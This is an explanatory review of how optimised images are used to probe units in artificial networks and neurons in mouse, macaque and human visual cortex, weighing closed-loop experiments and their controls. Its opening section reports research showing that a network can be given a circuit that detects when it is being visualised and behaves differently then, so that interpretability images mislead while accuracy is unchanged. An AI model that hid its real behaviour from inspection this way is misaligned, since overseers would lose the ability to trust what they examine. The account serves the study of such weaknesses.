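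The optimised images were clearly informative, since participants were close to chance without references. The comparison favours photographs in one way, because participants had to judge photographs, which are easier to match with other photographs. That is fair if the aim is to explain how a unit responds to photographs, but the experiment doesn't test which kind of image drives the unit most. The test photographs also came from the extremes of the unit's responses, so 82% is probably higher than people would manage with less clear-cut pairs.

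Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's optimised image can be unrelated to what the unit responds to in photographs. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or an image being optimised, and switches between two behaviours accordingly. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its optimised image showed a doughnut. They could also make the optimised images show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needed no detector, gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical optimised images without changing accuracy.

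In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) confirmed that visualisations can be made misleading, but found that the photographs that most strongly activated a unit still largely reflected its real preference.

The manipulations show that two systems can respond alike to photographs and still have entirely different optimised images, though no one has manipulated the visual cortex in this way.

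Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. For each object category, they compared the activity that an optimised image produced in every layer with the activity produced by photographs. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same category typically scored 1 and two of different categories scored 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, optimised images scored around 0, so an optimised image of a cat produced activity no more like that of a cat photograph than an aeroplane photograph did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

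They conclude that optimised images do not explain how networks process natural images. There is good evidence that the middle layers respond differently to optimised and natural images, at least for this network and this method of optimisation. It is less clear what this implies about the features in an optimised image. The image may repeat a cat's eye a dozen times, which would change the overall pattern of activity even if the unit also uses the eye in photographs. The test result also doesn't cast doubt on whether the image drives the unit, because the image was optimised to do so.

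Their theoretical result concerns how much the most and least effective images reveal about a unit's other responses. Take two units that each add up two features of an image, z₁ and z₂, both limited to values between 0 and 1:

f_A = 0.9z₁ + 0.1z₂

f_B = 0.1z₁ + 0.9z₂

Both units give their highest response, 1, when both features are at 1, and their lowest, 0, when both are absent. Their best and worst images are therefore identical, so the optimised images alone can't distinguish the units. But an image with only feature 1 evokes a response of 0.9 in unit A and 0.1 in unit B.

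Geirhos and colleagues prove more generally that, for several broad classes of function, including neural networks, nobody can guarantee a better prediction from the extreme images than the midpoint between the highest and lowest responses, which may be wrong by half the range. The extreme images can't guarantee reliable predictions even for a sum of features like the one above, though they can for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input.

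These worst-case results apply to someone who knows only the extreme images and the responses to them. A researcher with an encoder can also get its predictions for any other image and use them to investigate which features matter. The proof gives reason not to infer a neuron's tuning from how its best image looks. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such images to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside photographs.

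### Optimised images that resemble natural ones inside the network

Some of the weaknesses found in these studies are specific to particular methods. Görgün and colleagues optimised an image for each category of a ResNet-50, then had the same network classify them. With the standard method, used by Borowski and colleagues and by Geirhos and colleagues, the network assigned only 21% of the images to the intended category. With MACO, a newer method, it assigned 29%. The optimisation had raised the score of the intended category, but other features in the images raised the score of a different category even more.

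Their own method, VITAL, adjusts an image until its feature strengths have a similar distribution to those in reference photographs, rather than maximising the activation. The photographs are either from the category or the ones that activate the unit most, and VITAL compares features at several layers of the network. For units inside the network, it also gives more weight to features that contribute to the unit's activation, so that grass, for example, doesn't appear in the image for a bird's beak just because the two occur together in photographs.

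The ResNet-50 classified 99.9% of VITAL's images correctly. An older method had already reached 100%, so testing whether a different network recognises the images is a more demanding check. CLIP put 67% of VITAL's images in the right category, close to its 69% for real photographs, but only 30% of the older method's. The 58 participants in a study also rated VITAL's images as clearer than those of the other methods, and described them in words closer to the true category.

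This answers part of the criticism, since an optimised image need not be alien to the network or to people. But the study compared synthesis methods only with one another, so it doesn't overturn Borowski and colleagues' finding that photographs are more informative. VITAL also copies the feature statistics of reference photographs instead of searching for the strongest response, so it is poorly suited to finding a stimulus that drives a unit harder than any photograph does, as XDream's goldfish image did.

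## Recordings from animals shown their neurons' predicted best images

To test an optimised image on a living neuron, researchers have to compute the image, find the same neuron again and record from it while the animal views the image. These images have generally made their target neurons respond strongly. Any further conclusion depends on which neurons the researchers tested and which other images they showed.

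### The steps of a closed-loop test

In 2019, Walker and Sinz ran a closed-loop test on the primary visual cortex of five mice, using a procedure they named an inception loop. It had five steps:

1. On the first day, each mouse saw 5,000 photographs once and another 100 photographs ten times each, for half a second at a time. The researchers recorded more than 2,000 neurons per mouse with calcium imaging.
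2. Overnight, they fitted an encoder with three layers shared by all the neurons and a separate readout for each one. It also took account of running, pupil size and eye position, which they could measure but not control.
3. They chose 150 neurons per mouse and computed an MEI for each by gradient ascent, averaging the gradients of four copies of the encoder trained from different random starting weights. They then gave all the images the same average brightness and contrast.
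4. On a later day, they found the same neurons again by matching their positions in three-dimensional scans of the tissue. To check the matches, they compared each cell's responses to the same set of photographs on different days.
5. They showed the mouse all 150 MEIs in random order, mixed with control images, 20 times each.

Matching neurons incorrectly in the fourth step would usually make an MEI look worse than it is, because the researchers would be testing one neuron's image on another neuron. Such errors are therefore unlikely to produce a false success.

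This encoder learned only from the recordings, so the features in the MEIs can't have come from a network pretrained to name objects. Those features could still reflect the encoder's architecture, the smoothing applied during the search or the photographs used for fitting.

Many of the MEIs contained sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes. When Walker and Sinz compared each neuron's predicted and recorded responses to all 150 MEIs, the correlation averaged 0.68.

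### What each control rules out

A neuron might respond to its MEI because it responds to any sharp, high-contrast pattern. Other neurons' MEIs are a good control, since they come from the same procedure and have the same contrast. In the mice, neurons consistently responded more strongly to their own MEIs than to those of other neurons. The encoder had therefore captured something particular to each neuron, but this control can't show that an MEI excites a neuron more than a good photograph does.

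To test whether the deep encoder's extra complexity makes a difference, Walker and Sinz also generated images from a linear–nonlinear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple output curve. The best image for such a model is its pattern of weights. They also searched for the best Gabor pattern, a small patch of stripes that fades at the edges, because traditional accounts of V1 treat such patterns as optimal.

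For the comparison with photographs, they screened 5,000 new pictures. They masked each one to match the MEI's size, position and contrast, then showed the one with the highest predicted response. Without the mask, something in the photograph's surroundings might suppress the neuron's response and make the comparison unfair. In a separate session, they showed the same photographs unmasked.

The table gives the results reported by Walker and Sinz. "Significant" means that the difference was significant for that neuron on its own.

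| Control image | Neurons tested | Stronger response to the MEI | Significant, favouring the MEI | Significant, favouring the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model's image | 750, from five mice | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150, from one mouse | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best masked photograph | 150, from one mouse | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, unmasked | 150, from one mouse | 102 | 62 | 11 |

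Overall, the MEIs drove stronger responses in every comparison, but not in every neuron. If all 150 neurons had responded equally to the MEI and the masked photograph, about four would have shown a significantly stronger response to the photograph by chance. The actual number was 11, so a few neurons probably did respond more strongly to a photograph, even though the search covered only 5,000 photographs.

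The choice of neurons biased the comparison with the linear model in the deep encoder's favour. Walker and Sinz first selected neurons that responded reliably and that both models predicted reasonably well. From these, they picked the neurons for which the deep encoder's accuracy exceeded the linear model's by the most. The linear model's images were especially likely to evoke weaker responses than the deep encoder's in such neurons, so 569 out of 750 is probably a higher share than a random sample would give.

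They also used each MEI as a template, predicting a stronger response to a photograph the more closely it matched the MEI pixel by pixel. The MEI predicted responses to photographs less well than the linear model's image did, even though the MEI usually excited the neuron more. The image that best excites a neuron can therefore be a poor guide to how it responds to other images.

### Pushing V4 beyond its natural range

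Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, ran a closed-loop test in macaque V4 using implanted electrodes, each of which probably recorded several neurons. At 68% of the recording sites, their synthesised images evoked stronger responses than any of the natural images tested.

The researchers also tried to drive one site while keeping the others' responses low, which is harder. A busy, high-contrast image might pass the first test by exciting a whole population, but to pass this one an image must excite the target site and contain little that excites its neighbours. They only partly succeeded, but their control extended to sites with overlapping receptive fields.

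Celeghin and colleagues suggest using such control to study how brain regions influence one another. Researchers could set the activity of one region with an image and measure the effect on another. The image would only have to produce the intended activity, whether or not every feature in it contributes to the neurons' response.

### Single neurons in macaque V4

The best image for a recording site may combine the preferences of several neurons. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine therefore isolated single V4 neurons in an experiment published in 2026. In 100 sessions with two monkeys, they lowered a thin 32-contact probe through the depth of the cortex and recorded more than 1,200 neurons. In each session, the monkey saw 9,000 to about 12,000 greyscale photographs, each for 0.12 seconds.

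Their encoder used features from a middle layer of a ResNet-50 trained to name objects and to keep its output stable under adversarial perturbations. They fitted a separate readout for each neuron and averaged the predictions of five fits. Predicted and recorded responses to test photographs correlated at 0.43 on average across all the neurons. The MEIs included fur-like textures, grids, curved strokes and shapes resembling eyes.

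The closed-loop test used one of the monkeys. A temporary probe can't follow a neuron for days, so in each of 24 sessions the team recorded, fitted the encoder and showed the MEIs on the same day. After fitting the encoder, which took about two minutes, they chose the six neurons whose responses it predicted most accurately and computed their MEIs.

For each of the six neurons, the researchers also screened 5,000 photographs not used for fitting. They cropped these to the shape of the MEI, matched their contrast and kept the seven with the highest predicted responses as controls. The monkey then saw each neuron's MEI and seven controls, 48 images in all.

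To check that they were still recording the same cells, the team sorted the spikes twice, once for the first part of the session and once for the whole recording. They accepted a match only if at least 95% of the spikes assigned to a neuron in each sorting belonged to a single neuron in the other. Of at most 144 chosen neurons, 82 passed. They then dropped 27 whose responses to a repeated set of 75 photographs correlated at less than 0.5 between the two parts, which left 55.

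On average, these neurons responded more strongly to their own MEIs than to their own control photographs, other neurons' MEIs or other neurons' controls. All three differences were highly significant. The control photographs closely resembled the MEIs, so the MEIs' advantage over them must come from fairly fine differences.

The team also found that the correlation between the encoder's predictions and the recorded responses averaged 0.61 both for ordinary full-screen photographs and for the images from the closed-loop test. This suggests that the encoder's accuracy carried over to optimised images, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because 42 of the 48 closed-loop images were cropped photographs and only six were MEIs.

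Of the 48 images, eight were made or chosen for the neuron and 40 for other neurons. An encoder that could only tell these two groups apart would therefore get a positive correlation. The average scores were the same, but scores for the closed-loop images varied more between neurons, with a standard deviation of 0.20 compared with 0.11.

Celeghin and colleagues write that responses in closed-loop tests match the predicted firing rate. In the V4 experiment, however, the predicted rates were sometimes on the wrong scale, which the experimenters attribute to slow drifts in the neurons' overall firing. Such drifts matter little when all the images appear in random order within one session, because they affect MEIs and controls alike.

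### How the choice of neurons and photographs affects the result

The neurons in the closed-loop test were easier to predict than the V4 population as a whole, with an average correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.43. An encoder that predicts a neuron poorly is less likely to find an image that drives it, so MEIs may work less well for the other neurons. The result therefore applies to well-predicted V4 neurons in one monkey.

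Dropping the 27 inconsistent neurons was a sensible guard against mistaken matches, but it may also have removed some correctly matched neurons whose responses were noisy or had changed during the session.

Ding and colleagues checked for this kind of selection bias in mouse V1. Their main closed-loop tests used neurons that seemed unusually tolerant of changes to the image. They then repeated the tests with neurons drawn at random from the 79% of cells in each recording whose responses were reliable and well predicted. The findings held for this broader group.

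The Baylor team drew a wider conclusion from the MEIs of all 889 neurons with a correlation above 0.3, reporting that neurons recorded along the same probe tend to have similar MEIs. When 25 members of the participating laboratories compared MEIs from one session with a random set, they judged the single-session MEIs more alike in 73% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. All the neurons shared one backbone, so the backbone alone can't explain why those recorded together had more similar images.

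It could, however, explain why many of the team's 17 groups of MEIs resembled features inside Inception-V1. The team interprets this resemblance as a sign that V4 and artificial networks encode images in similar ways. But they computed the MEIs through a ResNet-50, which had learned to classify the same collection of photographs as Inception-V1, so some resemblance would be likely even if V4 used rather different features. Reviewers also objected that the team had used only one architecture.

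When experimenters use the encoder to select control photographs, they may miss photographs with a feature that excites the neuron but that the encoder doesn't capture. The MEI would then be compared with controls that excite the neuron less than better-chosen photographs would.

In the earlier example with 5,000 photographs and a correlation of 0.6, about 70 photographs would evoke a stronger response than the top-ranked one. Showing the top seven helps a good deal, because the strongest response among them would average about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, and only about seven of the 5,000 photographs would exceed that. But the average response to all seven would be only about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and some 150 photographs would exceed that.

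Beating the best of the seven controls is therefore a much harder test for an MEI than beating their average. To avoid the optimiser's curse, researchers should identify the best control in one set of trials and compare it with the MEI in another. They could also include the photographs that evoked the strongest recorded responses earlier in the session, since choosing these doesn't depend on the encoder. The Baylor team had shown each of those photographs only once, so they would have needed to retest a fair number to find the ones that reliably evoked strong responses.

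The team's method still has merit. The same imperfect encoder produced the MEI and chose the photographs, and its errors can do more harm when it synthesises an image than when it selects one. The MEIs' advantage therefore shows that, with this encoder, synthesising an image works better than choosing one from 5,000 photographs, though a photograph the encoder didn't choose might have done better than the MEI.

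### Whether synthesis and screening find the same features

In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) used encoders of macaque V1 and V4 to synthesise images with the highest and lowest predicted responses for each neuron. They also screened 1.2 million photographs for the same two extremes, and gave all the images for a neuron the same overall contrast.

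Both methods found similar features. Predicted responses in V1 were strongest for edges and gratings at one orientation, while those in V4 were strongest for curved contours, textures and particular combinations of colours. The images with the lowest predicted responses also had a consistent structure. For example, a V1 neuron that preferred one orientation might have its lowest predicted responses to a different orientation or texture.

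A photograph can't contain artefacts of gradient ascent, so if a feature appears in both the synthesised images and the top photographs, the synthesis procedure is unlikely to have created it. The feature could still come from the encoder, because both methods rely on its predictions. Karantzas and colleagues therefore scored the images again with a second encoder, which for V4 had a different architecture and learned from the recordings without a pretrained backbone. In its predictions, the images meant to excite the neuron again ranked near the top compared with 200,000 other images, and those meant to suppress it ranked near the bottom. However, both encoders had learned from the same neurons' responses.

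The study also compared predictions with recordings, using 75 test photographs for V1 and 150 for V4. The photograph with the highest predicted response usually evoked one of the neuron's stronger responses. For neurons that fire steadily when the screen is grey, the photograph with the lowest predicted response usually reduced firing below that level.

For very selective neurons, predictions of the lowest responses were no better than guesses. These neurons hardly respond to most photographs, so there is little difference among their weakest responses to predict. Karantzas and colleagues point out that earlier closed-loop experiments had confirmed that images designed to excite neurons do so, while images designed to suppress them remain largely untested.

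They also measured how well the two extremes account for a neuron's behaviour. They described each of about 200,000 images by how similar a person would find it to the neuron's most and least exciting photographs. In V4 neurons with steady background firing, these two similarities explained 23% of the variance in predicted responses. Replacing the two extremes with random images reduced this to 4%. Knowing a neuron's best and worst images clearly helps explain its predicted responses, but most of the variance remains unexplained, at least with this measure of similarity.

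### Letting the neuron guide the search

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used XDream, without an encoder, to search for images that excited neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of six macaques. Xiao and Kreiman later tested the same method on artificial networks.

Each search began with 40 random grey textures, generated from 40 codes. The monkey saw each image for a tenth of a second while the researchers counted spikes. The algorithm kept the ten codes whose images had evoked the most firing and added 30 new ones by mixing and altering the existing codes. It repeated this for up to 250 rounds, over one to three hours. Noise in the recordings could still mislead the search.

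Responses to the synthetic images changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, with average increases of 25 to 84 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. Responses to a fixed set of reference images, shown throughout, stayed about the same or fell slightly, so the neurons had not simply become more excitable.

The comparison with natural images was less one-sided. The strongest response to a synthetic image differed significantly from the strongest response to a reference image in 25 of the 46 experiments, and the response to the synthetic image was stronger in 24 of those. In the other 21 experiments, the difference was not significant.

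The exception was a site that responded best to photographs of the monkeys' caretaker in a protective mask and gown. It fired about four more spikes per second to these photographs than to the best synthetic image, a difference of 3.7% of the site's maximum. Few researchers would have thought to include such a picture, and without it the synthetic image might have seemed to produce a stronger response than any natural image.

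These comparisons of maximum responses are subject to the optimiser's curse, but Ponce and colleagues also collected new trials. For sites in three monkeys, they showed the final synthetic images again, with photographs whose AlexNet representations were similar to those of the synthetic images, moderately similar or very different. The synthetic images evoked the strongest responses, followed by the most similar photographs.

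They also tested the method in V1, where they could measure a neuron's preferred orientation independently with striped patterns. In six searches in a seventh monkey, the orientations in the final images correlated with this measured tuning at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled the pairings. The search can therefore recover a simple, known preference in real neurons.

### Why an effective image may not be the best one

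A closed-loop test can show that an image is effective, but an untested image may evoke a stronger response. The recordings contain signs that better images exist. Some mouse neurons responded more strongly to a photograph than to their MEI. Ponce and colleagues also report that their synthetic images could outperform images optimised with network models of the neurons. In that comparison, the encoder's best image was not the neuron's best, although the generator and the search method may account for part of the difference.

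A neuron may also have no single best image. The Baylor team ran 50 searches for each of 889 V4 neurons, starting from different random noise. Depending on the neuron, the predicted response to between 3 and 42 of the resulting images was at least 90% of the highest. These images usually showed the same feature at a different position, size or orientation.

Searches guided by the same neuron on different days produced similar but not identical images. Ponce and colleagues doubt that they found the global optimum and question whether a neuron should have one at all. Using a different generator with the same neuron can also produce quite different images.

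Researchers can get closer to the best image by repeating the loop. Walker and Sinz ran it only once, but suggested that further rounds could test images close to the MEI.

Benjamin Cowley and colleagues, in work published in *Nature* in 2026, alternated between recording from macaque V4 and retraining their encoder. According to Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*, the encoder's predictions were more than 30% better than those of competing models. Measuring how much of this gain came from choosing new images adaptively would require a comparison with an encoder trained on the same number of images chosen in advance.

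Cowley and colleagues then compressed their 60-million-parameter encoder into models 5,000 times smaller, with similar accuracy. They could trace how one of these models combined simpler features to respond to dots, which led to a testable hypothesis about the circuits of dot-selective neurons. Compression makes it easier to find out why a model responds strongly to an image, but the compressed model may reproduce the original encoder's mistakes.

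### Removing and replacing parts of the image

An encoder can be used to make a first guess about which parts of an image cause the response. In their last eight closed-loop sessions, the Baylor team optimised each MEI together with a transparency mask, with the masked MEI placed over randomly chosen photographs. The procedure made the MEI as transparent as possible while keeping the predicted response high, so that only the parts the prediction depended on remained visible. These MEIs drove the neurons about as well as the ordinary ones. But if the encoder wrongly gives weight to a feature, the mask will keep that feature too.

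Ding and colleagues recorded from mouse V1 neurons whose MEIs have a fixed part and a textured part. Blanking out the textured part reduced the response to 33% of the response to the full MEI, while blanking out the fixed part reduced it to 74%.

They conclude that both parts are necessary for a strong response. The evidence is convincing for the textured part but weaker for the fixed part. The fixed part adds to the response but isn't essential to it, since 74% is about the same as the average response to the varied images they describe as strongly exciting.

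Blanking out part of an image also lowers its total contrast, which could reduce the response whatever that part contained, so replacing the content is a better test. Ding and colleagues made images that combined the fixed pattern with crops of the neuron's preferred texture, then replaced one part at a time. Replacing the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs lowered the response to 55%, and replacing the preferred texture with textures preferred by other neurons lowered it to 74%. The content of both parts therefore matters. The wrong pattern in the fixed part may even reduce the response more than a blank does, though the two experiments started from different images.

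They also tested whether any small change to a neuron's MEI would preserve its response. For 318 neurons, they altered the MEI in random directions and selected natural image patches that resembled it. All of these images were closer to the MEI, pixel by pixel, than the varied images that the encoder had predicted would excite the neuron. Yet the randomly altered images evoked only 55% of the response to the varied images, and the natural patches 63%. The encoder had correctly identified which changes matter little to the neuron, and a search limited to images close to the MEI would have missed them.

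The same tolerance could have arisen if the mice saw too poorly to tell the varied images apart. Ding and colleagues checked this by using the activity of the whole recorded population to distinguish pairs of these images. For the median neuron's pair, they succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, so activity in the visual cortex reflected the differences even though the target neuron's response changed little.

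An eye-like MEI in V4 would need a similar test. Researchers could remove the dark centre or the surrounding ring, replace each with a different pattern of equal contrast, and compare the drop in firing with the drop the encoder predicts. The Baylor team showed the monkey only whole MEIs, so their recordings can't reveal which parts of the eye-like images the neurons responded to.

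## Brain scans of people shown optimised and natural images

Most tests of optimised images in people use fMRI, because only small groups of neurological patients have electrodes placed on the brain. Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, knew of no earlier study that had scanned people viewing images synthesised to drive particular brain regions. In their experiment and those that followed, optimised images usually evoked stronger responses than ordinary pictures, but seldom outperformed the best photographs selected with an encoder.

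### What changes when the target is a region

The voxels in these experiments were roughly 10 to 27 cubic millimetres. At the density given in *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades*, each would contain about 160,000 to 430,000 neurons, and researchers then average the voxels across a region. Better scanners would help only partly. In *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, Logothetis (2008) argues that fMRI is limited mainly because it reflects the activity of large populations, and much less by hardware.

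Averaging over neurons can change which image produces the strongest response. Suppose a face region contains ten equally large groups of neurons, and a good face photograph drives every group at 60% of its maximum. An image optimised for one group drives that group at 100% but the other nine at only 40%. The region's average response to this image is 46%, compared with 60% for the photograph.

Each image also gets few repeats. The mice described earlier saw each MEI 20 times. Gu and colleagues had 480 images to show in one session and time to show each about 1.2 to 1.7 times on average, so they compared whole sets of images. Averaging over 40 images reduces independent noise by a factor of about six, so the average response to a set can be fairly precise even when responses to single images are noisy.

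Researchers fitted most of the encoders to responses from people other than the volunteers who saw the optimised images. The participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) spent 30 to 40 sessions in the scanner, which gave Gu and colleagues more than 20,000 responses per person for fitting. New volunteers usually come for one or two sessions, so researchers average the predictions of the eight NSD participants' encoders and hope the average fits the new volunteers too.

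Researchers also compute the images before the scan, because fMRI makes it difficult to adjust them during the scan. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, is fast enough to allow such adjustments. In *MindPilot* (2026), ten people memorised a target picture and then viewed images that a program adapted using their EEG. The program's similarity scores correlated with the participants' ratings of how close each image was to the target. But EEG has much lower spatial resolution than fMRI, so it is poorly suited to isolating an area like the FFA.

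### Optimised images against average and top photographs

Gu and colleagues targeted three regions: FFA1 (the rear part of the FFA), the EBA, and VWFA1, part of the visual word-form area. For each one they prepared four sets of 40 images:

- the photographs with the highest predicted responses, out of 72,000 from NSD
- photographs with a predicted response close to the average
- synthetic images optimised for the highest predicted response
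- synthetic images optimised for an average predicted response

The encoders used AlexNet features. To synthesise an image, the researchers first found which of the generator's 1,000 object categories gave the highest predictions, then optimised the rest of its input.

Six new participants viewed all 480 images. In all three target regions, the images with the highest predictions evoked significantly stronger responses than those with average predictions, for both photographs and synthetic images. This is a success for encoders fitted to other people, but it is an easy test for a face area, because an encoder could pass it just by telling faces from other things.

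Responses to the synthetic images and the top photographs did not differ significantly in FFA1 or the EBA, and in VWFA1 the photographs evoked stronger responses. The generator had learned to draw objects and produced speedometers, bottles and watches with unreadable markings, while the photographs included road signs with clear text.

The researchers also examined nearby regions with similar preferences. The synthetic images evoked stronger responses than the top photographs in two of them, the face area of the anterior temporal lobe and a body area called FBA1. The photographs evoked the stronger responses in two others, a face area in the medial temporal lobe and the second part of the word-form area.

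The two results favouring synthetic images are less impressive than they seem, because in both regions the top photographs had not evoked significantly stronger responses than the average photographs. Gu and colleagues had chosen the top photographs for FFA1 and the EBA, so they may have been poor stimuli for these neighbouring regions. Searching the same 72,000 photographs specifically for the anterior temporal area might have found better ones.

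### Gains and encoder accuracy

The gain in response from average to top images was larger in participants whose responses the encoder predicted more accurately. This was true for both photographs and synthetic images. Gu and colleagues measured the gain as Cohen's d, the difference between the two sets' average responses divided by the standard deviation within them. They conclude that better encoders give more precise control.

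That may be true, but part of the relationship follows from how they measured accuracy. They used the correlation between predicted and measured responses to the same top and average images. Suppose an encoder gives every top image one high prediction and every average image one low prediction. With equally large sets, its correlation with the measured responses is

r = d / √(d² + 4)

A participant with a gain of 0.5 would then have an accuracy of 0.24, and one with a gain of 1 an accuracy of 0.45. In this example, accuracy and gain rise together by definition. The link was looser in the experiment because the accuracy scores pooled the images for all three regions, but noisy scans would also lower both numbers. Measuring accuracy on a separate set of ordinary photographs would be a better test.

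### A second scan with personalised images

The six participants responded quite differently to the same images. Correlations between participants' responses ranged from 0 to 0.35, although noise accounts for some of the disagreement. In most cases, two measurements of the same person agreed more closely than measurements of two different people.

Gu and colleagues therefore built a personal encoder of FFA1 for each participant, which combined the eight NSD encoders' predictions p₁ to p₈:

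p(x) = b + w₁p₁(x) + … + w₈p₈(x)

This method has only nine parameters to fit, so 384 images from the first session were enough. However, it can't capture a preference that is missing from all eight encoders.

In a second session, each person saw 128 images: 64 from their own encoder, 40 from other participants' encoders and 24 from the group encoder. Half of each kind were synthetic. Personalisation had no detectable effect in FFA1, the region it was meant for. The personalised synthetic images evoked almost the same response there as the group synthetic images (a difference of −0.002 standard deviations, p = 0.98) and only a slightly larger one than the synthetic images from other participants' encoders (0.07, p = 0.44).

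The gains appeared further forward in the brain. In the second part of the FFA and in the medial and anterior temporal face areas, people responded more to their own synthetic images than to other people's, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. In the medial temporal area, they also responded more to their own images than to the group's, by 0.21 standard deviations. Personalised photographs did not significantly increase responses in any face region.

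Gu and colleagues suggest that people differ more in the later stages of face processing. This is plausible, but the trend from earlier to later regions was not significant (p ≈ 0.10). It is also odd that images optimised for FFA1 showed their benefit everywhere except in the earliest regions.

Personalised synthetic images again produced stronger responses than personalised photographs in the anterior temporal face area, by 0.10 standard deviations. But the group encoder's photographs had outperformed the personalised photographs there by 0.14, so they did at least as well as the personalised synthetic images. This estimate is rough because there were only 12 group photographs. The synthetic images' advantage in this area is the best evidence from these scans that synthesising images can work better than selecting photographs, but it seems to depend on which photographs serve as the control.

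### Images made for different regions

Shinkle and Lescroart synthesised images for five brain regions: V3, the object-selective lateral occipital area, the FFA, the EBA and the retrosplenial cortex. They then tested whether each region responded more to the images made for it than to those made for the other regions. In each of two participants, four of the five regions responded most strongly to their own images. The difference was significant in the FFA, EBA and retrosplenial cortex of the first participant, but only in the FFA of the second.

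If there were no real effect, ten comparisons would produce a significant result in the right direction only about once in every four experiments, so four such results are good evidence of some selectivity. A general response to synthetic pictures can't explain the differences, since the same procedure produced all the images. However, the researchers report no photographs as controls.

Shinkle and Lescroart then averaged the predictions for four people and showed the resulting images to four others. V3, the EBA and the FFA each responded significantly more to the images optimised for them. The responses were about as large as in the first experiment, so using other people's encoders did not obviously weaken the effect.

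### Raising and lowering the amygdala's response

In a November 2026 version of *NeuroVolve*, Chen and colleagues targeted the amygdala, a deep structure that has an important role in emotion but is not primarily visual. Its fMRI signal is also noisy. Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, had already fitted amygdala encoders to scans of 20 people watching a film. The correlation between predicted and measured activity averaged only about 0.05, compared with 0.22 in early visual cortex. Jang and Kragel also synthesised images for parts of the amygdala but tested them only on the encoders.

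Chen and colleagues used two encoders, each an average over the eight NSD participants. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Take a photograph with a predicted amygdala response close to zero, and convert it into a list of numbers with BLIP, a network trained on pictures and text.
2. Adjust the numbers for 500 steps to raise or lower the response predicted by the first encoder, which works from the numbers alone.
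3. After every ten steps, turn the numbers into five images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.
4. Score the images with the second encoder, which uses CLIP features of the image itself.
5. Find the earliest point at which the average score had made 95% of its largest change, and keep the best of the five images from that point.

The second encoder can detect when the generator fails to draw what the numbers represent, which the first encoder can't. Stopping early keeps the images varied, since later ones tended to converge on the same content. However, the second encoder also selects the final images, so its scores for them are subject to the optimiser's curse, and only the scans provide an independent check.

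The images meant to raise the response mostly showed faces with strong expressions, such as smiles and open mouths with visible teeth. Those meant to lower it showed buildings, vehicles and other outdoor structures, without people.

Six new participants viewed five sets of 65 images and saw each image twice. The researchers excluded a seventh participant who moved too much. Three sets contained the photographs with the highest, lowest and closest-to-zero predictions, and the other two were the generated sets. The table compares the measured responses, with p values corrected for ten comparisons.

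| Comparison in the amygdala | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-predicted photographs and near-zero photographs | Higher | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Images generated to raise the response and near-zero photographs | Higher | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Images generated to raise the response and highest-predicted photographs | No significant difference | 0.87 |
| Lowest-predicted photographs and near-zero photographs | Lower | 0.002 |
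| Images generated to lower the response and near-zero photographs | Lower, but not significantly | 0.088 |
| Images generated to lower the response and lowest-predicted photographs | No significant difference | 0.74 |
| Images generated to raise the response and images generated to lower it | Higher | 4.1 × 10⁻¹² |

The generated images started from the near-zero photographs, so the optimisation did raise the amygdala's response, but no higher than a search through existing photographs had.

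The test could have missed a small advantage for either kind of image, so a p value of 0.87 doesn't prove that they are equally effective. With 65 images per set and this correction, a difference is significant only if it reaches about half the standard deviation between images in the same set. The lowering results also need care, because the two sets hardly differed from each other even though only the photographs passed the significance threshold.

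These tests average over participants, so they are better evidence that the effect holds across images than that it holds across people. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis, allowing for differences between participants. The images generated to raise the response still produced a higher response than the near-zero photographs, but the evidence for the difference was much weaker (p = 0.034). When they tested each side of the brain separately, only the right amygdala showed a significant rise, and neither kind of image significantly lowered the response on either side. There is therefore fairly good evidence that pictures can raise the amygdala's response, but only weak evidence that they can lower it, even for photographs.

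In both this experiment and that of Gu and colleagues, participants saw images in blocks, each drawn from a single set. If a participant became more alert during a block of smiling faces, the response to every image in that block could rise. The mouse and monkey experiments avoided this by mixing the images in random order.

### Off-target responses as a diagnostic

Chen and colleagues also measured responses in 378 regions across the rest of the brain. Compared with the near-zero photographs, the generated images changed activity in much the same pattern as the photographs chosen for the same purpose. The two patterns of change correlated at 0.82 for the sets meant to raise the amygdala's response and 0.69 for those meant to lower it. Both correlations are somewhat inflated because the two patterns share a baseline.

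Responses to generated images and photographs differed in 78 regions for the raising sets and 84 for the lowering sets. V4 and V8, both mid-level visual areas, responded more to the generated images in both cases. In the left V4, the t statistic, which measures a difference relative to its uncertainty, was 2.97 for the raising sets and 6.05 for the lowering sets. In the left V8, it was 3.85 and 5.10.

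A difference that keeps the same sign when the goal is reversed is unlikely to come from the goal. Let D₊ be how much more a brain region responds to generated images than to photographs when the goal is to raise the amygdala's response, and let D₋ be the same difference when the goal is to lower it. The average, (D₊ + D₋)/2, estimates the effect of what all the generated images have in common, and half the difference, (D₊ − D₋)/2, estimates the effect of the goal. In V4 and V8, the common effect is clearly positive.

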